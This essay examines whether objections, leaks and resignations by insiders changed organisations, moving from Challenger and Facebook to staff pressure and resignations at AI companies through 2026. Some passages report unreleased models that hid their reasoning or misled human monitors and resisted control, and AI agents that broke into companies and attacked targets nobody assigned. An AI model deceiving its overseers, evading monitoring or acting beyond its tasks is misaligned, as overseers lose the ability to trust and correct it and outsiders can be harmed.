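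McDonald told the commission about the argument, and Boisjoly gave it his memos. Thiokol then moved both men away from their normal work. After protests from Congress, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly became ill and left.

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, flew it again with the new joint, and set up a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. The government also stopped using the shuttle to launch most commercial satellites. Much of this would have happened without the engineers, because launch film and recovered wreckage pointed to the joint. But without them, the public might never have learned that NASA's managers had heard the warning, and the commission would have had less reason to criticise how NASA made decisions.

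Some of that reform did not last. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven more astronauts, another board found that NASA had not fixed the organisational problems behind the first accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers an explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal after each safe flight, so replacing a few reckless managers would not have been enough.

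### Facebook's internal research

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the SEC. Some described the company's research into whether Instagram made teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. She gave up her job and risked a lawsuit, though she had legal help and said her cryptocurrency investments left her financially secure.

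Facebook replied that she had misrepresented the research. It said that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Neither side could establish cause and effect from survey answers, but the documents made it hard for Facebook to deny that its own researchers had raised these concerns.

Haugen testified to the US Senate in October 2021 and then to the British and European parliaments. Before she testified, the European Commission had proposed the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Britain had published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021. People often credit her with influencing both laws, and she may have strengthened them or made them easier to pass. In the United States, two senators who had led hearings on her evidence introduced a children's online safety bill. The Senate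 passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. California passed a law on products used by children in 2022, but a federal court blocked it the following year.

Facebook, now Meta, suspended its plan for an Instagram for children within two weeks of the Journal's first article. This is probably the clearest effect of the disclosures on the company's conduct. Meta introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers in 2024, but by then more than 40 American states were suing it over harm to children, so Haugen's disclosures were only one possible cause.

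Her disclosures may also have made the company more secretive. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told the Senate that the company's lawyers had restricted or suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Documents given to Congress suggested that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research within weeks of her leak. Meta denied suppressing anything and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. If the researchers are right, later insiders will have less evidence to disclose.

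### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Who heard the objection | What objectors gave up | Organisation's conduct | Rules | Trajectory | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Army and advisers in 1945, then senators | A job (Rotblat), later clearances (some signers) | No change to the bombing | Civilian control in 1946 | Arms race continued | The bombing |
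| SDI pledge | Congress and the public | Grants, in some cases | Other researchers took the money | None | No clear effect | Similar growth in funding |
| Soviet biological weapons | British and American governments | Careers and country | Official ban, visits to some sites | 1992 agreement, which lapsed | Smaller program, partly hidden | Cuts after the Soviet collapse |
| Challenger | Managers, then a commission | Normal duties, one career | Launch went ahead, then a new joint and safety office | New limits on commercial launches | Shuttle flights stopped for 32 months | An inquiry and a new joint |
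| Facebook | Press, SEC and legislators | A job | Children's Instagram suspended | Possibly stronger laws in Europe | No clear effect | The European laws, in some form |

Objectors had the least effect when they argued with people who already knew the facts and had decided what to do. Stimson's advisers understood the bomb, and Thiokol's managers had seen Boisjoly's warnings. Pasechnik and Haugen, by contrast, told outsiders something new. An AI researcher who asks executives to cancel a training run they have just approved is in much the same position as Boisjoly was on the night before the launch.

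Documents helped when others could use them. Boisjoly's memos proved to the commission that he had recognized the danger before the accident. But the Franck Report was also carefully written, and it failed. Pasechnik's knowledge was valuable because experts could visit the places he described.

To act on a disclosure, the people who received it also needed power over the organisation. A presidential commission could question NASA's managers in public, but Britain and the United States could not force Russia to open its military laboratories. Even a powerful recipient can act too late, as the Challenger engineers won their argument only after seven people had died.

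### Why famous cases mislead

A list of well-known cases makes success look much more common than it is, because biographers seldom write about objectors who resigned and changed nothing. The Challenger engineers are famous because the shuttle exploded. If the joint had held, their objection would have looked like excessive caution, and few people outside Thiokol and NASA would have heard of it. Rotblat's departure might be little known if he had not won a Nobel Prize half a century later. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but most histories mention only a few who spoke out.

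The well-known cases also leave out some successes. An engineer who persuades her manager to postpone a launch may prevent the accident that would have drawn attention to her objection. We would therefore probably overestimate how often public disclosure works if we judged by these cases, and they offer little evidence about how often quiet objections do.

To estimate a success rate, a researcher would need a list of everyone who objected to comparable programs, whether or not their objections succeeded. Five cases would be too few even if they were a random sample. If two of the five had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. The rate would also depend on what counts as success, since the atomic scientists failed to stop the bombing but later helped defeat the May-Johnson bill.

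## Collective pressure by AI company staff

Employees who object together should be harder to replace, and so harder to ignore, than one who objects alone. Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He counts the work of journalists and outside critics as well as staff, and he doesn't weigh the successes against the failures.

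His two reasons lead to different predictions. Fear of losing people should matter mainly when the objectors could plausibly leave and would be hard to replace, as Hirschman would expect. If a company gives way out of goodwill, a good argument from a few people should sometimes be enough. A company may also agree because it gives up little by doing so, or because customers, investors or politicians want the same thing.

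### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Most Google employees learned only in early 2018 that their company was supplying software for it. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

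On 1 June 2018, about two months after the letter became public, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. The following week, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had won most of what they wanted, though the principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

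Wiblin's explanation fits this case fairly well. A dozen resignations hardly mattered to a company of about 85,000 people, but AI researchers were scarce and Google's rivals wanted them. Dropping the contract also cost Google little. Google told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million, and even the $250 million a year mentioned in internal emails would have been less than 0.2 percent of its parent company's 2018 revenue. Journalists and academics were criticising the contract too, which gave Google other reasons to drop it.

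Google's withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon's Maven program somewhat, but the program kept growing. The Intercept reported in 2019 that another company would take over Google's work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the best-known contractor. It won a Maven contract worth $480 million in 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion.

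Google's pledge lasted more than six years. In February 2025 the company deleted its passage ruling out weapons and surveillance, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were also allowing military uses of their models. Keeping the pledge would have cost Google more business than in 2018, and employees who objected to military work had fewer rival companies they could move to.

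### The threat that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors bring him back and then resign. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered jobs to all of them. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for his return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat, and Altman was still chief executive three years later.

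Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board to bring Altman back. The directors had explained their decision poorly, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, changed his mind and signed the staff letter. The board might have lost even without the letter. But with a working company and a new chief executive, it could have resisted investors for a while. It had no obvious way to run OpenAI if more than 90 percent of the staff left.

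The staff could threaten to leave together because doing so carried little risk. Microsoft's offer meant they would still have jobs, and as the number of signatures grew, each person could see that they wouldn't be leaving alone. This matters in threshold models of collective action, in which people join once enough others have. The staff also had money at stake, because many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

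The result was the opposite of what many safety advocates wanted. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control of the company so that the board could put the mission ahead of profit, and the departing directors included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to the AI safety community. The staff showed that the board could not use its most important power against their wishes. However, the board's complaint was about Altman's honesty, not whether to build a dangerous model, and some of the company's safety researchers also signed the letter.

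A demand to stop training a model would probably divide a company's staff rather than unite them in this way, and it could reduce the value of their shares. A mass move to Microsoft would also not have reduced capabilities work, since the same people would have continued it there.

### Military contracts after Maven

Staff campaigns against later military and government contracts have mostly failed.

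| Action | Demand | People involved | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-ins at Google offices, April 2024 | End Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government | Dozens | Kept the contract and fired about 50 employees |
| Letter at Google DeepMind, May 2024 | End contracts with military organisations | Nearly 200, about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff | Kept the contracts |
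| Open letter at Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight | Several hundred | OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, then tightened the wording |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 600 | Google signed an agreement for classified work |

The February letter came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to allow those two uses, and the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The signers wanted Google and OpenAI to refuse as well. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement, saying it contained similar limits. A few days later OpenAI kept the agreement but added explicit wording against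 domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. Many users were deleting ChatGPT in protest at the time, so OpenAI may have been more worried about customers than about staff.

Wiblin's theory offers a partial explanation for why Google's employees had less influence in 2026 than in 2018. Nearly 5 percent of the company supported the Maven letter in 2018. The 600 signers in 2026 were about a third of 1 percent of the more than 180,000 people employed by Google's parent. The Pentagon had also become a more important customer for AI companies, so meeting the same demand would have cost Google more.

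Some staff have tried to make their threats more credible by organising formally. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to seek recognition, with military contracts among their main complaints. A union, unlike a letter, could coordinate a strike. But if British law forced Google to recognise the union, the company would only have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and could still refuse to discuss who uses its models.

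### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement had 1,134 signers on the first day. The total later passed 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone while its competitors continued.

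CNN's report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), makes the request sound stronger than it was. The signers wanted the ability to slow development if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This limited request helped them attract people who disagreed about the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive.

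Many of the signers were executives, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold wrote. The companies gave up nothing by agreeing, because the request was to the government and nobody threatened to resign. Their support is therefore poor evidence that they fear their staff.

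The statement may have mattered more for what the signers learned about one another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Employees who had assumed their colleagues were unconcerned could now see which of them had signed. That might make it easier to organise a later protest that required greater sacrifice, although the signers had not agreed on when a slowdown would be justified.

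AI companies have slowed some of their work since July, but causes other than staff pressure are easier to identify, such as the security concerns behind OpenAI's first pause. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He had already signed the statement himself, so the essay doesn't show that his employees changed his mind.

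On 30 November Amodei made a more specific proposal, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. This is close to the kind of tool the signers wanted, but it would apply to only one company and last less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants in law.

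The US government has done less. President Trump signed the voluntary accord in September and has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Congress had not acted more than four months after the July statement. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which could change that. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. If Congress passes a law, legislators may be responding to those voters more than to the statement.

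### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. Critics mainly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July.

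Critics thought this would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Wiblin points out that under the draft, a court order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding checks. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of California's SB 53.

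Some of the criticism overstated what the draft said. Hashim wrote that it would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but Wiblin noticed that the relevant clause was not connected to the part that overrides state law. States would therefore have kept that power under the leaked wording, though Wiblin suspected that Anthropic meant to remove it. Hashim also credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft pretty reasonable, but weaker than he would have liked after the summer's incidents.

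iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) dates the company's reply to 18 October, two days after the leak. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on state law was not precise enough and said that Anthropic would revise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also promised to look again at the damage thresholds and at ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. On the court's role he offered only further discussion, arguing that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this, since the administration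 had already forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

The company's position had moved further by 30 November. InfoCom reports that Amodei now wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. This and his call for government or licensed outside testers answer two of the critics' main objections, at least in outline. A finished bill would still have to specify whether states could halt a model under their stricter rules.

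Staff pressure may have contributed, but there is little public evidence that it did. The critics who spoke publicly were mostly outsiders. Wiblin asked Anthropic employees to speak up against the proposal, and in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* Mowshowitz hoped they would ask questions. Neither could say how many had done so. Cimino replied so soon after publication that public embarrassment is enough to explain the first concession. The November election may help explain the later one. Democrats had largely resisted overriding state laws, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. After they won both houses, Anthropic had less chance of getting such a provision and lost less by dropping it.

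Amodei credits Anthropic's principles for much of its safety record. In a reply to one critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better but listed choices that had lost it business. For example, it kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it improved safeguards against hacking, and probably lost much of its lead over competitors. If he is right, goodwill explains more of Anthropic's conduct than fear of its staff does. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the delay was expensive. The two motives may also be hard to separate in a company that recruits people by promising to be careful.

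### Warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It relied on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, they described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control.

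Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources believed researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In these replies, neither company committed to what the most worried insiders wanted.

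Anthropic announced its pre-training delay six days later, saying it would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The insiders' concerns in Axios may not have prompted the delay. The training had been due to start in November, so the company may well have made the decision before Axios published anything. Anthropic's staff could still have influenced that decision by raising the same concerns in private.

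Two dozen anonymous sources can tell the public about a disagreement, but they give executives little idea of how many people would resign over it. The 700 signatures at OpenAI in 2023 made that number clear. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants the public to hear directly from the employees who are raising the alarm. Legislators could then question them about what they had seen, but the employees would give up the anonymity that made some of them willing to talk.

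## Public resignations from AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The insiders who described their fears to Axios in November 2026 stayed anonymous and mostly kept their jobs. Since 2024, other AI researchers have resigned and publicly explained why. Most changed little that outsiders can see, but one helped end an OpenAI practice within a week of the first news report about it.

### The agreement Daniel Kokotajlo would not sign

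Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. His exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported in Vox that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and said so publicly, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

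Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also denied knowing about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents containing the threat, some of them signed by Altman. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the agreements, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

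This is strong evidence that publicity caused OpenAI to drop the agreements. OpenAI had used them for years and dropped them six days after the public learned of them. They were what Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and no new law or court ruling required the change. The practice had clearly lasted so long because most of the people who knew the terms had signed a promise not to mention them.

Altman said OpenAI had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. If so, the work began around the time Kokotajlo left, and people who left later might have received better terms without any publicity. But it seems less likely that OpenAI would have written to people who had already signed, and released them, if nobody had complained.

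Kokotajlo shares the credit with Piper, who obtained documents that he could not have published alone. Two famous researchers had also resigned from OpenAI that same week, so journalists were already asking why its former staff said so little. Vox reported an uproar among OpenAI's own employees, who often received most of their pay as equity and had assumed that nobody could take it back. Even those with no worries about AI safety therefore had a reason to object to the clause.

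The reversal was also easy for OpenAI. It gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and it didn't have to delay a model or lose a customer. The effect was on company conduct, and it reached at least one other company. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would stop using non-disparagement clauses, which it had put in some severance agreements, and would not enforce the old ones.

Once OpenAI had withdrawn the threat, other people could also speak at less risk. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 and at first declined to say why. He later explained his reasons in interviews, signed the "Right to Warn" letter with Kokotajlo, and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. We can't know whether he would have spoken if the threat had remained.

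### Jan Leike and the team he left

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, had led its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI created the team in 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received the promised share.

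Within days of the two resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. It described this as integrating safety work more deeply into its research. Leike had wanted more people and resources for the problem, so the most visible change after his resignation was contrary to what he wanted.

Leike's departure may have made it easier for OpenAI to break up the team, because with both leaders gone, nobody senior was left to defend it. But if OpenAI had been denying the team computing power for months, as Leike said, it might have broken up the team even if he had stayed. Either way, the result fits Hirschman's warning about losing the most committed critics first.

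On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. In September the board replaced it with a more independent committee that could delay model releases. Leike's criticism may have contributed to the board's decision to set up the first committee, but OpenAI also faced a scandal over its exit papers and had just begun training a new model, which it gave as the occasion for the committee. OpenAI did not credit Leike, so the evidence of his influence is much weaker than in Kokotajlo's case.

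Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work from him, also moved to Anthropic that August. OpenAI therefore lost two heads of alignment research in three months, though both stayed in the field. Whether this made AI safer depends on whether they could do more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and on how much worse OpenAI's models were without them.

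Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* lists seven safety researchers known to have left OpenAI in about six months, including Leike, Sutskever, Kokotajlo and Saunders. The list is evidence that the company was losing safety staff, but not that all seven left in protest. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

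### The resignations of February 2026

Several people left AI companies in the second week of February 2026 for quite different reasons, though news reports often treated their departures as a single wave.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a resignation letter on 9 February warning that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a wider set of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, both for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry next. The letter did not name a decision that Anthropic should reverse, and no change in Anthropic's conduct can be traced to him.

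Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, made a much more specific objection. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times two days later. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and she worried that earning money from advertisements would increasingly tempt OpenAI to use what it knew to influence them. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, but she suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free access, or putting an independent body in charge of how OpenAI used the data.

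OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. It continued the test and later showed advertisements to more people. Hitzig had a clear demand and a large audience but did not get what she wanted. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to refuse because most of its users paid nothing, whereas giving up the exit agreements had cost it far less.

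Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left the same week. Journalists mentioned them alongside Sharma and Hitzig, but their public farewells were friendly and raised no safety objections. Counting them as protesters would overstate the number of protest resignations.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She believed OpenAI had not thought enough about domestic surveillance and weapons that could kill without human authorisation. OpenAI tightened the agreement by adding wording on surveillance several days before she announced her resignation. She might have argued for the change beforehand, but her leaving cannot have caused it.

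### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation is harder to judge because so much else happened in the weeks around it. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pre-training, had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that neither was acting responsibly.

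He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that he thought the summer's incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He suggested that avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

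Coxon disclosed that executives and senior researchers at Anthropic were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. Some colleagues confirmed this. Evan Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that was clearly on track. Coxon did not accuse the company of a hidden offence. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected pressure to make companies cut corners.

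Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a rise in the company's value. But he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it less likely that the warning was marketing for the company, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably lower, because X counts views and one person can account for several. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views for the first post by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's.

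paddo thinks the difference came from senior colleagues endorsing what Coxon said. The timing allows it. Each post on X has an identification number that encodes when it was made, and the numbers put Hubinger's endorsement about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post. But Coxon also had advantages that Leike and Sharma lacked. He spoke a few weeks after the public had learned that AI agents were breaking into companies. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. Critics saw this as evidence of a coordinated campaign. Preparing the press would help to explain how the message spread, but it has no bearing on whether the message was true.

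### What followed, and whether he caused it

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did those who acted cite Coxon? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–30 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by AI agents | No, he had not yet spoken | |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a plan to ban superintelligence | No, he had not yet spoken | The summer's incidents |
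| 8 September | Coxon resigns | | |
| 9 September | Sanders says he will soon introduce the bill | Yes | He had announced the plan six days earlier |
| 8–12 September | AI company staff urge executives to pause | Yes | The incidents, and worries they already had |
| 8–12 September | Altman tells staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals | Not in reports of the meeting | Weeks of discussion at OpenAI |
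| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower progress | Not in the essay, but he agreed with Coxon when asked | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| By 14 September | President Trump rejects new guardrails on AI | No sign that he did | His existing opposition to slowing AI |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of a new model | No sign that it did | The model's behaviour in internal tests |

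Hajdari dates Sanders and Casar's plan to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, which would mean the resignation didn't prompt it. The plan would permanently outlaw the development of superintelligence in the United States, pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Before the plan appeared, Casar's office had already called for congressional hearings and a full investigation in its letter to Anthropic about the July disclosures.

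Politicians did respond to Coxon's resignation. Sanders cited him when he promised to introduce the bill, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, using the resignation to argue that the danger was real. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the thread scary. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, mentioned Coxon in a statement arguing that voluntary pauses were not enough. But Sanders and Public Citizen already favoured strict rules, so their statements don't show that Coxon changed anyone's position. Politicians also had other reasons to talk about AI that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points to anger about new data centres, electricity bills and jobs before the November elections.

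The best evidence that Coxon had an effect comes from inside the companies. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that his posts set off discussions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing. Six people told the reporters that some staff were now urging senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Employees responded to Coxon by name, and some went on to do what he had asked.

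Their reaction resembles Granovetter's threshold models. Many of Coxon's colleagues already thought AI was dangerous. He showed them that someone could say so openly, and when Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with him, anyone else who spoke up was less exposed. The employees in Isaac and Conger's account voiced their objections and kept their jobs. If his resignation made objecting easier for many people but persuaded few to leave, the companies faced more criticism but their research was little affected.

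How the executives responded is less clear. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too, but Isaac and Conger report that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to do so. When Altman later endorsed Amodei's essay, he wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. Those weeks began before Coxon resigned, though Altman might still have held the meeting, or spoken more plainly at it, because of the resignation.

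### Did Coxon prompt Amodei's essay?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the two men made similar arguments. The essay never names Coxon, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes, and it gives two other reasons why Amodei had changed his mind over the previous few months. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

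Amodei's earlier actions support his account. He had signed the staff statement about pacing in July, and on 31 August Anthropic had said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. If he already held these views, he could have written the essay without being prompted by Coxon's resignation. But four days was long enough to write 3,800 words, so the timing doesn't rule out Coxon's influence. Amodei also had a reason not to mention him, since a chief executive would not want to seem to be following someone who had just quit his company.

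On the day the essay appeared, CNN asked Amodei about the resignation. He said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He added that Coxon had considered Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the whole industry rather than Anthropic. That is only partly fair, because Coxon thought well of Anthropic's intentions but had written that neither company was acting responsibly.

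Amodei and Coxon also disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon thought a temporary ban on capability improvements might be necessary. The only step Amodei promised to take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to that of employees. Infobae objects that this lets outsiders check Anthropic's work without slowing it down. paddo says that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon and that the agreement changed nothing. However, Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, so the original essay led to at least one change in the company's conduct.

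Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of that change to credit to Coxon, though a dated draft of the essay would help settle it. If Amodei had finished the essay by 7 September, Coxon could have influenced only its publication date or final wording. The case for Coxon's influence would be much stronger if Amodei began it on 9 September, even though the essay gives other reasons.

### What governments and OpenAI did next

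Trump disagreed with both men. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes how Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Trump was replying to the industry's calls for caution, to which Coxon had contributed, but he had already opposed such rules before the resignation. At the end of September he signed the voluntary White House accord with the companies, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord can be traced back to Coxon only if he influenced the essay and the essay influenced the accord, and both links are uncertain.

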